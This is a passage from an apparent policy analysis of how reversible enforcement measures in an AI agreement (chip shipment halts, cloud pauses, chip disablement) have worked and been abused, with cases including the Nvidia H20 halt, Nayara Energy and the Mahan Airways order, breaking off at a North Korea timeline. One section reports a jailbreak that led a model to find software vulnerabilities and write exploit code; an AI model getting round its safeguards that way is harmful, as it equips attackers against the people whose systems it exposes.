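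The denial did not restore Chinese demand. Within weeks, news organisations reported that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and that Nvidia had told suppliers to suspend work on it. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. In December, Nvidia said it was developing optional software that could show customers where their chips were. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the security allegation may have been partly a pretext.

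Both sides were objecting to a control that an American company or government might operate secretly. A licence would answer much of the Chinese complaint if all parties had inspected its design and it needed signatures from more than one of them. It would not answer Reber's, because a shared control is a shared point of failure even when its design is open. Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips without restrictions, but that does not make him wrong.

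The episode also suggests that a government may steer buyers towards other suppliers without waiting for proof of a kill switch. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state able to make its own advanced chips could gradually leave such a system by producing chips without the controls. Chinese-made chips would carry a licence mechanism only if Beijing required it.

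## Whether the reversible measures can be undone

Tiered triggers let governments halt chip shipments, pause cloud access or disable chips on fairly weak evidence, on the premise that they can undo these measures if the suspicion proves wrong. If they can't, a false alarm does more harm than the threshold formula accounts for, and each measure should require stronger evidence. Governments and companies have already interrupted chip sales and cloud services for other reasons, which provides some evidence of how well sales and services recover. For disabling chips, the closest evidence comes from training runs that crashed.

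### Shipments: the H20 halt

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, which stopped the sales. Nvidia (2025) reported the damage seven weeks later, in its results for the quarter that ended on 27 April:

- It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter before the new requirement.
- It could not ship a further $2.5 billion before the quarter ended.
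- It took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and for supplies it had committed to buy. In April it had expected a charge of $5.5 billion, as Fortune (2025) reported.
- It forecast that it would lose about $8.0 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter.

The halt had lasted only 18 days when the quarter ended, yet Nvidia had already taken the whole charge. A company writes down inventory when it no longer expects to sell it at a good price, so the charge reflected how long Nvidia thought the halt would last. Nvidia had designed the H20 mainly for one country, and the government had given no end date. A halt with a fixed end date would probably have caused a smaller write-down, because Nvidia could have stored the chips and waited.

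In July 2025, the US government said it would license the sales. This largely reversed its earlier action, though the licence requirement remained. The interruption had lasted about three months, close to the 60 or 90 days suggested earlier for a provisional halt.

The trade did not recover. The dispute over alleged kill switches broke out within weeks. H20 sales in Nvidia's third quarter were about $50 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). That is roughly 1% of H20 sales in the quarter when the halt began.

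In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, which has roughly six times the H20's performance, to approved Chinese customers. The formal rule followed in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists its conditions, which include independent testing in the United States, a 25% tariff on chips passing through the country, and a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use. By mid-May, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten companies.

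China set up its own approval process in response. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports that the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, approved nothing for eight months and then began deciding purchase by purchase. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. Their American licences reportedly allow up to 100,000 each, but most of those chips must stay outside the mainland, largely in Hong Kong.

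Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about half its H20 sales in early 2025. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecasts, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not explain why or say whether the decision was permanent. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Sixteen months after Washington lifted its halt, the main obstacle to sales was on the Chinese side.

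### How far China has moved to domestic chips

Estimates of Nvidia's remaining share of the Chinese market differ widely. The brokerage Bernstein put it at about 40% in 2025, roughly level with Huawei's, and predicted it would shrink to around 8% in 2026 while Huawei's grew to about 50%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors the share had fallen from 95% to zero, but he was lobbying against export controls, so he had a reason to stress the damage.

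*Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (The Standard, 2026) gives the research firm IDC's shipment figures for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 34% of the total and 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28%, up from more than 300,000. Four other Chinese makers together had 19%. IDC's growth rates imply that Nvidia's share had been about 64% a year earlier. The count may include smuggled chips, and it weights weak and powerful chips equally. Even so, it shows that Nvidia lost much of its market share in a year but still shipped more chips than Huawei.

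The H20 halt caused only part of this. China's share of Nvidia's revenue had already fallen from 26% in 2021 to 13% in 2024, as Washington tightened its controls. Chinese chipmakers had been trying to become self-sufficient since the United States cut off Huawei in 2019. Beijing would probably have promoted domestic chips even without the halt, which gave it another argument for doing so.

The shift has also gone less far in training, the activity a FLOP limit is meant to control. According to a leaked transcript, which DeepSeek has not confirmed, the Chinese AI company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model and received 16,000. He reportedly expected the shortage to last around three years. Tom's Hardware also reports that DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train a model on Huawei chips and went back to Nvidia for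 training, using Huawei's chips to run finished models. A Chinese developer that trains large models may therefore still want American chips, if its government lets it have them.

The H20 halt covered a whole country, was not based on any accusation that the buyers had broken an agreement, and followed three years of tightening controls, so Chinese officials had good reason to expect more restrictions. A 60-day halt on the next delivery to one company, the buyer of the 5,000 missing chips, with a published reason and end date, would give a government much less cause to build a rival industry. If such halts became frequent, though, buyers might begin to plan around them, and it would then matter little that each one was short.

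A supplier that lifts a halt can deliver the goods and restore the buyer's place in the queue, but the buyer has still lost months of computing and may remain less willing to depend on the supplier. Suppliers can lose too. Nvidia lost billions of dollars even though it was not suspected of anything, so estimates of the harm from a false alarm should include the losses of firms that the accuser never meant to target.

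### Cloud access: Nayara Energy

Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns 49.13% of the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft, which supplied its email and other office software, suspended service. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, saying that Microsoft was keeping it from "its own data, proprietary tools, and products" although it had paid for the licences in full (The Week, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025).

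The court issued a notice to Microsoft on Monday 28 July. Microsoft restored the services two days later, shortly before the hearing and 12 days after the sanctions. Nayara then confirmed that its data was intact and said its business had not been disrupted, according to Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025).

Of the three measures, this one was undone most fully. Microsoft had kept the files, so restoring access mostly meant switching accounts back on. The cloud suspension was a small part of the company's troubles. The refinery cut its output that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions.

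Nayara's reassurance deserves some caution, because two days earlier it had called the same services critical, and a refiner under sanctions has a reason to reassure its customers. It had also found a substitute within days. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* describes its move to the Indian provider Rediff for communications during the outage. Rediff also runs the news site that reported the restoration. It is unclear how much of Nayara's business stayed with Rediff afterwards, but the move shows how soon a customer may start leaving.

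The way the suspension ended is less encouraging for an agreement that depends on undoing its measures. There was no suspicion to disprove, and the EU did not lift its sanctions. Microsoft said only that it was discussing "service continuity" with the EU, according to Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025). Nayara withdrew its petition because Microsoft had already restored the service, as Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, so no court ruled on whether Microsoft had been entitled to cut Nayara off. The judge left Nayara free to return to court if the problem recurred and told Microsoft to address any further concerns, according to WorldECR (2025).

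A private company decided when the suspension began and when it ended, and a lawsuit seems to have sped up the restoration of service. An innocent customer in a country with slower courts might have waited much longer, and a guilty customer with good lawyers could get its service back while the order against it still stood. An AI agreement would have to specify who tells the provider to restore access, and by when.

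Pausing a customer's access to rented AI chips is also harder to undo than pausing an email account. A provider can keep a customer's files at little cost, but chips are scarce, and the provider will want to rent a paused customer's chips to someone else. Rents for the H200 rose 160% between January and October 2026, and those for the older H100 rose 35%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A customer who rented H200s at the January price, lost them in a pause and had to rent them again in October would have paid 2.6 times as much. The pause is only fully reversible if the provider must hold the same chips at the same price, and someone then has to pay for the idle chips.

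### Disablement: what a stopped training run loses

A developer can resume training a half-trained model after the chips stop, because training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's internal numbers and everything else the job needs to continue. The developer reloads the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since. The time lost beyond the pause itself depends on how old that checkpoint is and how long the restart takes.

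Large training runs crash so often that engineers have measured how long they take to restart and how much storage their checkpoints need. Reflection, an AI developer, trained its Beam model on 6,144 Nvidia chips, and the main stage lasted 21.9 days. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records 103 recoveries during that stage, about one every five hours. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the first resumed step. The job then needed a median of 50 minutes to get back to 95% of its normal speed, so a typical restart took about an hour. In 19 cases the job crashed again before it had reached full speed. Each full checkpoint took up 7.7 terabytes, which would fit on a few ordinary hard drives.

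Other measurements are similar, though on very different scales:

| Training job | Interruptions | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 504 chips | Not comparable | 0.98 hours of lost work on average, and 33 minutes to load the checkpoint |
| 6,144 chips (Beam) | One every five hours | About an hour, mostly at reduced speed |
| About 100,000 chips | One every 18 minutes | The whole job stalls for about 10 minutes |

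The first row comes from *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) and the last from *PHOENIX* (2026), which repeats figures from another study. In that study, developers save a checkpoint every 100 steps of about 20 seconds each, or about every 33 minutes. A sudden order to disable the chips would therefore destroy at most about 33 minutes of work, and an order with an hour's notice would destroy almost none.

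Bigger jobs are harder to restart because every chip has to reconnect to the others. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites set-up times of up to 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) for 2,048 chips. Reflection cut its trainer's entire initialisation to 4.2 minutes on three times as many chips, so set-up time depends heavily on the engineering.

All these figures describe crashes that engineers set out to repair at once, not shutdowns of several weeks. After a long shutdown, some machines that had run hot for months may not start again, and the data centre's cooling, network and storage must be working before the chips can be used. The closest evidence on such a restart comes from Reflection, which finished its model despite several power failures that made its entire fleet unusable. It required every server returning from repair to pass a test of 2 to 2.5 hours, and operators could test many servers at the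 same time.

Reflection also used only 16 of the 18 servers in each rack for its main job and kept the other two in reserve. If 2% of servers failed to come back from a long shutdown, and the failures were independent, fewer than one rack in 100 would have fewer than 16 working servers. An operator without spares would have to wait for replacements. Allowing a few days for a large cluster to return to normal seems reasonable, but this is a guess.

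Checkpoints also let a developer move training to other chips and carry on. During a later stage of Beam's training, Reflection changed the number and arrangement of the training chips several times without losing any progress. Moving a checkpoint reduces the harm to an honest owner whose chips are disabled by mistake, but it equally helps a guilty owner who has chips elsewhere. Inspectors could seal the storage as well as switch off the chips, but this would make the measure harsher for the innocent.

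Restarting from a checkpoint does not recover lost time or customers. A developer that loses a month may release its model after a competitor's, and a company whose cluster serves paying users loses that revenue as soon as the chips stop. Some of those users will go elsewhere within days, as Nayara did. Letting approved models keep running during a dispute, as suggested earlier, would protect those users while still stopping a training run.

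### What thirty idle days would cost

Rental prices give a rough value for the lost computing. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two figures for mid-October: an average of $2.74 per chip per hour in an index of actual transactions, and a median of $3.53 in a sample of advertised prices. For a cluster of 100,000 H100s disabled for 30 days, the sum is:

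100,000 chips × 720 hours × $2.74 = about $197 million

At the advertised price it would be $254 million. The calculation assumes that the chips would otherwise have been busy all the time and that an hour of their work is worth what people pay to rent it. Several things could move the total:

- The owner saves electricity. If each chip draws 1.3 kilowatts including cooling, and power costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the saving is about $6.6 million, or 3%.
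- Nobody rents 100,000 chips by the hour. Year-long contracts would be a closer match, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that prices for H100s rose 40% on its index of these.
- Prices change quickly. If the 35% rise since January applies to the transaction price, the same shutdown would have cost about $146 million at the start of the year.
- Newer chips rent for more, and a developer close to releasing a valuable model might lose far more than the rent.

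Switching the chips off and on again adds little to what a 30-day shutdown costs their owner. An hour of recovery for the whole cluster costs $274,000, and 33 minutes of lost work costs about $152,000. Together they come to about 0.2% of the cost of the 30 days.

At the same price, holding back 5,000 chips for 60 days would deprive the buyer of about $20 million of computing. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would earn about $39 million a day if they rented for no more than H100s. Beijing's reluctance to let them in suggests that it puts a high value on not depending on American chips, and a refund for a mistaken halt would not make up for that dependence.

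### Costs and duration

| Measure | Direct cost | Lasting effect | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment halt on a whole country (H20, about three months) | $4.5 billion charge, and about $10.5 billion of sales lost or forecast to be lost | Buyers and their government turned further towards Chinese chips | Licences returned with one decision; sales had not fully recovered after 16 months |
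| Shipment halt on one buyer (5,000 chips, 60 days; illustration) | About $20 million of computing | Probably slight the first time, more if halts recur | Delivery time, if the supplier has kept the chips |
| Cloud pause (Nayara, less than two weeks) | Nayara reported no disruption, having earlier called the services critical | Data intact; customer found a second provider | Two days from the court's notice |
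| Disablement of 100,000 H100s (30 days; illustration) | About $200 million | Delayed releases and lost customers; training progress survives | About an hour after a crash; perhaps days after a long shutdown |

Disabling the 100,000 chips costs about $6.6 million a day, so a three-day stop for an inspection costs about $20 million and a 90-day stop costs nearly $600 million. The lasting damage doesn't grow at a steady rate. Customers of a cloud or AI service may begin to leave in the first week, and those who have finished moving are unlikely to come back just because service resumes. After that, the damage may slow because the customers most able to leave have gone.

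A halt to shipments can impose much of its cost on the first day. Nvidia based its write-down on its expectations, and Chinese buyers had reason to plan for the next halt as well as the current one. Shortening a halt from 90 days to 60 would help less than announcing a firm end date and keeping to it. If a government extended its first few halts, companies would stop believing its later end dates.

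These cases also show an exception to the order of severity in the earlier illustration, which gave a shipment halt a cost of 1 and disablement of a cluster a cost of 10. That order holds for a halt on one buyer, but a halt on a whole country can cost far more than switching off a single cluster for a month. A national halt is also harder to undo, because a buyer can restart its own chips much more easily than a supplier can win back a market. An agreement that put all shipment halts on the lowest tier would allow the most lasting of these measures on the weakest evidence. Negotiators could avoid this by limiting the low threshold to halts that name a buyer, cap the number of chips and state an end date, and by requiring at least as much evidence for a national halt as for disablement.

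## Whether low thresholds invite abuse

Applying a low threshold only to halts on one named buyer would limit the damage from an honest mistake, but it would do less to stop a government from using a weak suspicion to hobble a competitor or win a concession. Governments can also misuse a provisional measure unintentionally, by making it much wider than the suspicion warrants or leaving it in place for years. There seems to be no count of such cases, and those that become public mostly went badly, so they are better evidence of how misuse happens than of how often it does. The best-documented cases come from the United States, which controls technology that many other countries depend on.

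### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the AI developer Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals; Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
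| 16 June | Leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) discuss how allies could regain access |
| 18 June | Four members of Congress ask Commerce to explain its evidence |
| 23 June | A customer, Legion Legaltech, sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce lets listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

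The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code, but it ran that test itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

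The government described something more serious. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). But according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter contained no specifics and officials had offered only verbal evidence. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency. He told Congress in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026), but when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of the department.

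Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs a licence. It has often sent these to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user never receives the model. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face but notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if existing law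 clearly covered it.

The order was therefore much wider than the evidence, whichever account of the jailbreak is right. Commerce lifted it after 18 days. The main technical change was a new filter that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic also made concessions that went well beyond the one flaw that prompted the order. It promised the government earlier access to new models, a share of its computing power for testing, and faster warnings about jailbreaks. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restriction on Fable 5 after the company had committed to look for and address security risks.

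It is harder to tell whether the order had another purpose from the start. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, after a dispute over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as vindication. But *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House soon asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, so Anthropic was not the only target of government pressure. Kessler's testimony is better evidence of a secondary use. He said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored a voluntary scheme for showing models to the government before release. The emergency measure had become a way to enforce a scheme that Congress had not made compulsory.

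Allies mostly responded by seeking exemptions. At the G7 summit in Evian, leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron took up the matter with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order "a massive wake-up call" in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026), though he sells a competing product. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis disagrees that the order was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe and thinks it may have answered a real security concern, even if clumsily. Still, governments that had made no accusation lost access for over two weeks because of a flaw in an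 American product.

### A 180-day order that lasted more than 17 years

BIS also has a measure designed to be provisional, the temporary denial order, which bars a company or person from trade in goods covered by American export rules. BIS can issue one without hearing the other side or proving that a violation has already occurred, on the ground that the order is necessary to prevent an "imminent violation". The order expires after 180 days unless BIS renews it. A violation can be imminent either in time or in "degree of likelihood" (quoted in Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023), so officials need not expect it soon.

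On 17 March 2008, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued such an order against Mahan Airways, an Iranian airline, along with the British group Balli and an Armenian airline, Blue Airways. It believed they had sent three American-made Boeing 747s to Iran without permission and were preparing to send three more. In September 2009, BIS stopped renewing the order against Balli and Blue Airways, which it thought had ceased operating, but it kept renewing the one against Mahan. Each renewal before May 2023 lasted no more than 180 days, so BIS must have renewed the order at least 30 times by then. Its *Order Renewing Order Temporarily Denying Export Privileges*, from October 2025, extended the order again, more than 17 years after the first.

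That August, BIS changed the rule so that it can renew an order for up to a year at a time if the target has shown a pattern of "apparent violations". It used this power to renew its order against Mahan (*Order Renewing Order Temporarily Denying Export Privileges*, Federal Register, 2023). The violations need only be apparent, and after 15 years the order still rested on suspected breaches.

The restriction on Mahan may well be justified. The US Treasury sanctioned Mahan in 2011 for supporting Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and BIS has accused it of many further attempts to obtain aircraft and parts. But BIS is misusing the order by keeping a permanent policy in a form that spares it from proving its case. Forced-labour orders that stand for years without a finding have the same defect, but they have no expiry date, whereas the order against Mahan had one and officials renewed it.

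An expiry date may usually guard against abuse better than an appeal does. BIS issued an order in August 2022 against the Belgian businessman Hans De Geetere and his company. They appealed in February 2026, and the judge recommended dismissing the appeal as moot, apparently because the order had lapsed long before (Federal Register, 2026).

### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), over the court's arrest warrant for Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Khan then reportedly lost his email account, which Microsoft hosted. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) says that Microsoft later corrected this testimony as inaccurate, after reporting indicated that it had warned the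 court to cut Khan off or lose service entirely.

Everyone knew what Khan had done, so a higher evidentiary threshold would not have protected him. The American government was using its power over technology companies to punish a decision it disliked. An AI agreement would face the same risk if a member could order a cloud pause for reasons unrelated to AI training.

### Named grounds, and notice before acting

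A rule requiring accusers to state their grounds would have helped Anthropic most. The company had to infer the basis of the June order from a report it believed the government had seen. The four members of Congress, two from each party, asked which evidentiary threshold Commerce had applied, whether rival models had the same capability, and what would persuade it to lift the order (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). If Commerce had been required to answer those questions in its letter, it would have had to explain why a capability that other models might share justified withdrawing only these two models.

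A closed list of permitted grounds would have helped in the Khan case. An AI agreement could allow provisional measures only for reasons such as missing chips, unexplained computation or a refused inspection, which would exclude trade disputes and court cases. Such a list would have done little in the Mahan case, because American law has at times required BIS to define the violation that a temporary denial order is meant to prevent, and BIS could always define one.

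If the government had been required to give Anthropic written notice and time to fix the problem, everyone could have seen whether Anthropic refused, which would have tested the conflicting accounts of what happened before 12 June. But Fable 5 would have stayed available with the flaw in the meantime. That would have been dangerous if Sacks was right, though nearly harmless if weaker models could do the same things.

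Warning a suspect in advance is a bad idea when they can use the time to act irreversibly. Had BIS warned Balli and Mahan in 2008, the other three aircraft might have left for Iran. A warning alone can also do the damage. In February 2026, the US Treasury proposed cutting the Swiss bank MBaer off from American banks. The next day, MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order to revoke its licence and went into liquidation, so the Treasury never had to finalise the measure.

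The 5,000 missing chips are an easier case. A supplier can hold the next delivery, tell the buyer why, and give it two weeks to find the crates before the halt formally begins. The buyer can't exploit the notice, because the delivery is already on hold. But the operator of a running cluster could use two weeks to finish training or copy its model elsewhere, so negotiators would have to accept shorter notice, or none, before a cluster is disabled.

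### Scope depends on how people comply

Commerce's June order barred foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the flaw. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. The sanctions on Khan named one person but put the whole court's email at risk. In both cases a private company decided how to comply, and it had strong reason to be overcautious because violations could bring severe penalties.

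A rule on scope should therefore cover what the measure will stop once the provider complies, as well as whom it names. Commerce would then probably have had to start with something like the eventual solution, a filter that blocks risky requests and passes them to an older model. It would also have had to justify including Mythos 5. A way around Fable 5's safeguards gave little new reason to stop vetted partners from using a version that already had fewer of them. Commerce seems to have reached a similar view within two weeks, since the June letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) removed the licence requirement for named organisations.

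Mahan's case shows a different problem of scope. BIS can extend an order to "related persons", who may appeal their own inclusion but cannot challenge the underlying order or oppose its renewal. An AI agreement that extended a halt from a suspect buyer to its subsidiaries and suppliers would need to let those companies contest the suspicion about the buyer.

### Expiry and outside review

An expiry date is a weak check if the agency that wants the measure also decides whether to renew it. BIS's enforcement office requests each renewal against Mahan, and the official in charge of enforcement grants it. American courts have stricter limits on their own emergency orders. A federal judge can restrain someone without notice for no more than 14 days, and can extend the order only once, for the same period, unless the restrained party agrees to more. Under a 14-day limit, the June order would have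 expired on 26 June, the day Commerce began to relax it.

For an AI agreement, a cap on renewals would be more useful than a short first term. If BIS could have renewed its orders only twice, it would have had until September 2009 to prove that Mahan had committed a violation or release it. The cap would need the exception suggested earlier for suspects that keep inspectors out. The cap might also prompt officials to rush weak cases to a finding, though they would then have to defend those cases before whoever made the finding.

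Outside review exists for temporary denial orders, but its reach is narrow. A target can appeal to an administrative law judge, arguing that the evidence does not support the need for the order. The judge makes a recommendation, and the Commerce Department decides. Under the 2003 edition of the rules, filing an appeal did not suspend the order. In 2024, a judge found that BIS had "successfully demonstrated" the need for an order against Alexey Sumchenko, a Hong Kong businessman accused of shipping aircraft parts to Russia (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Denies Temporary Denial Order Appeal Involving Alleged Russia Export Violations*, 2024).

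The June order received even less scrutiny. Kessler said "is informed" letters do not need the formal sign-off that the State, Defense and Energy departments can give on licences. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that, without a proper review body, unverified corporate claims decide such cases. That fits this case, in which the accusation came from Amazon's researchers and much of the public rebuttal came from Anthropic's own tests.

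When a provisional measure works as intended and ends quickly, anyone is less likely to rule on whether it was justified. Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion Legaltech sued. Nayara Energy withdrew its case against Microsoft for a similar reason, and De Geetere's appeal came too late. An agreement could have reviewers rule even after the measure has ended, so that accusers build up a track record and wronged parties can claim compensation. No accuser should be able to block that ruling, as a founding member could under the MIRI draft.

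### Making the accuser pay

The threshold formula, in which a measure does harm C to an innocent party and averts a share r of the loss L, can show how far compensation would restrain an accuser. Suppose the accuser bears only a share s of C. Suppose it also gains an advantage B from the measure whether or not the suspect is guilty, for instance because a competitor falls behind. A self-interested accuser will act when the probability of guilt, p, satisfies

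p > (s × C − B) / (s × C + r × L)

With the earlier figures for a shipment halt (C = 1, r = 0.2 and L = 100), an accuser that bears all the harm of a mistaken halt and gains nothing will act when the probability of a violation exceeds 4.8%. If it bears a quarter of the harm and gains 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.25%. If the gain rises to 0.25, it will act without any evidence. With a gain of 0.2, making the accuser compensate innocent buyers in full (s = 1) raises the threshold from 0.25% to 3.8%.

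Compensation fails when B is larger than C, because the accuser would then pay the whole cost of a rival's delay just to see the rival delayed. Two governments racing to build the most capable AI might well make that trade for a national chip halt, but probably not for a halt to 5,000 chips. Compensation would also not have helped Khan, since the American government wanted the harm it caused. In the June case, it might have led Commerce to look for a narrower order. American law already applies this principle to private parties but exempts the federal government. Private parties must usually post security before a court grants them a temporary injunction, in case it turns out to be wrongful.

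The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and can penalise bad faith. Members must not make unfounded requests for challenge inspections. After an inspection, the Executive Council considers whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for one. If so, the Council must examine whether that state should pay some of the cost. This rule was still untested in 2021 because no member had requested a challenge inspection.

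Bad faith would be difficult to prove under tiered triggers, because a low threshold means that an accuser can nearly always point to some evidence. In June, Commerce could point to Amazon's report, regardless of how officials felt about Anthropic. Counting an accuser's mistakes does not solve this, because an honest accuser that acts whenever the probability of guilt is 15% will be wrong 85% of the time, three times in a row 61% of the time, and ten times in a row 20% of the time. A rule that punished governments after three mistaken halts would mostly punish honest ones and discourage them from acting on real warnings. Automatic compensation is the better main safeguard because it avoids the question of motive, with penalties reserved for accusers who fabricate evidence or hide what they know.

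### Chavez's rules for cutoffs

Pablo Chavez, a technology policy expert who has worked for Google and Microsoft, has published one of the more detailed proposals for limiting such measures. He argues that the United States can't credibly promise never to cut off an ally's access to American AI and cloud services, but can limit itself to defined circumstances:

- It would need a specific reason, such as sanctions evasion, diversion of technology to banned users, a serious security breach or theft of a model's weights.
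- It would normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem, and state which legal authority it was using. A faster track would cover narrowly defined emergencies.
- It would try lesser steps first, such as slowing the service or supervising a handover to another provider, and would keep health care and other essential public services running.
- If it restricted a whole model instead of a named party, it would have to justify the breadth and choose the narrowest form that met the concern.

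These rules would have prevented most of what went wrong in June. But Chavez's list of reasons for a cutoff includes "similar damaging actions", which would let a determined government add almost anything. He also sets no limit on how long a cutoff could last and offers no compensation for a mistaken one. He would write the rules first into export deals and later into American law. He points out that permanent statutes grant the power to cut people off, while restraints on it tend to be in executive orders, which the next president can revoke.

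He offers the rules only to allies and trusted partners, and only while they keep their own security commitments. This excludes China, the country whose compliance an AI agreement would most need. An ally can rely on American courts, shared interests and the political cost of breaking a public promise, but a rival would have to trust its accuser to decide whether a breach was serious, whether an emergency existed and which step was narrowest. Some of the protections would also help a violator, because a slow, supervised handover gives it time to finish training.

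Chavez's example of the satellite navigation system GPS suggests that a country might reassure a rival by giving up an ability. The United States used to degrade the civilian signal deliberately. It stopped in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building new satellites without the ability to do so. This was a stronger assurance than a promise not to degrade the signal, although it did not persuade Europe to abandon its own system, Galileo. An AI agreement cannot remove the ability to halt chips, because enforcement depends on that ability. Negotiators could instead divide it, for example by letting any two of three signers renew a licence. The text could include notice, narrow scope and a cap on renewals for rivals as easily as for allies. Someone whom neither side controlled would still have to judge whether a halt was justified.

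## Whether provisional measures escalate a crisis

A government can halt a shipment in good faith, on reasonable evidence and with a fixed end date, and still make a crisis worse, because the accused party might retaliate, expel inspectors or leave the agreement. Critics of tiered triggers can argue that a low threshold for mild measures would start more of these confrontations, some over violations that never happened. No AI agreement exists to test this, but governments have taken reversible steps in disputes over nuclear weapons and trade, with very different results.

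### North Korea and the fuel oil

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon and let IAEA inspectors monitor it. In return, the United States promised two nuclear reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), whose board represented the United States, South Korea, Japan and the European Union, handled the deliveries.

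In October 2002, American officials visiting Pyongyang accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, which would give it a second route to a bomb. They said North Korean officials admitted it, but North Korea later denied this. On 26 October, the American, Japanese and South Korean leaders declared that the programme violated North Korea's nuclear agreements, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*. The 1994 Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment, but it committed North Korea to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned it.

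President Bush decided to stop the oil shipments the night before KEDO's board met, the Southeast Missourian reported. That same day, a North Korean envoy in Hong Kong had warned that his government would treat a halt as a hostile act, according to VOA.

| Date | Event | Days since the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2002 | KEDO suspends oil deliveries from December | 0 |
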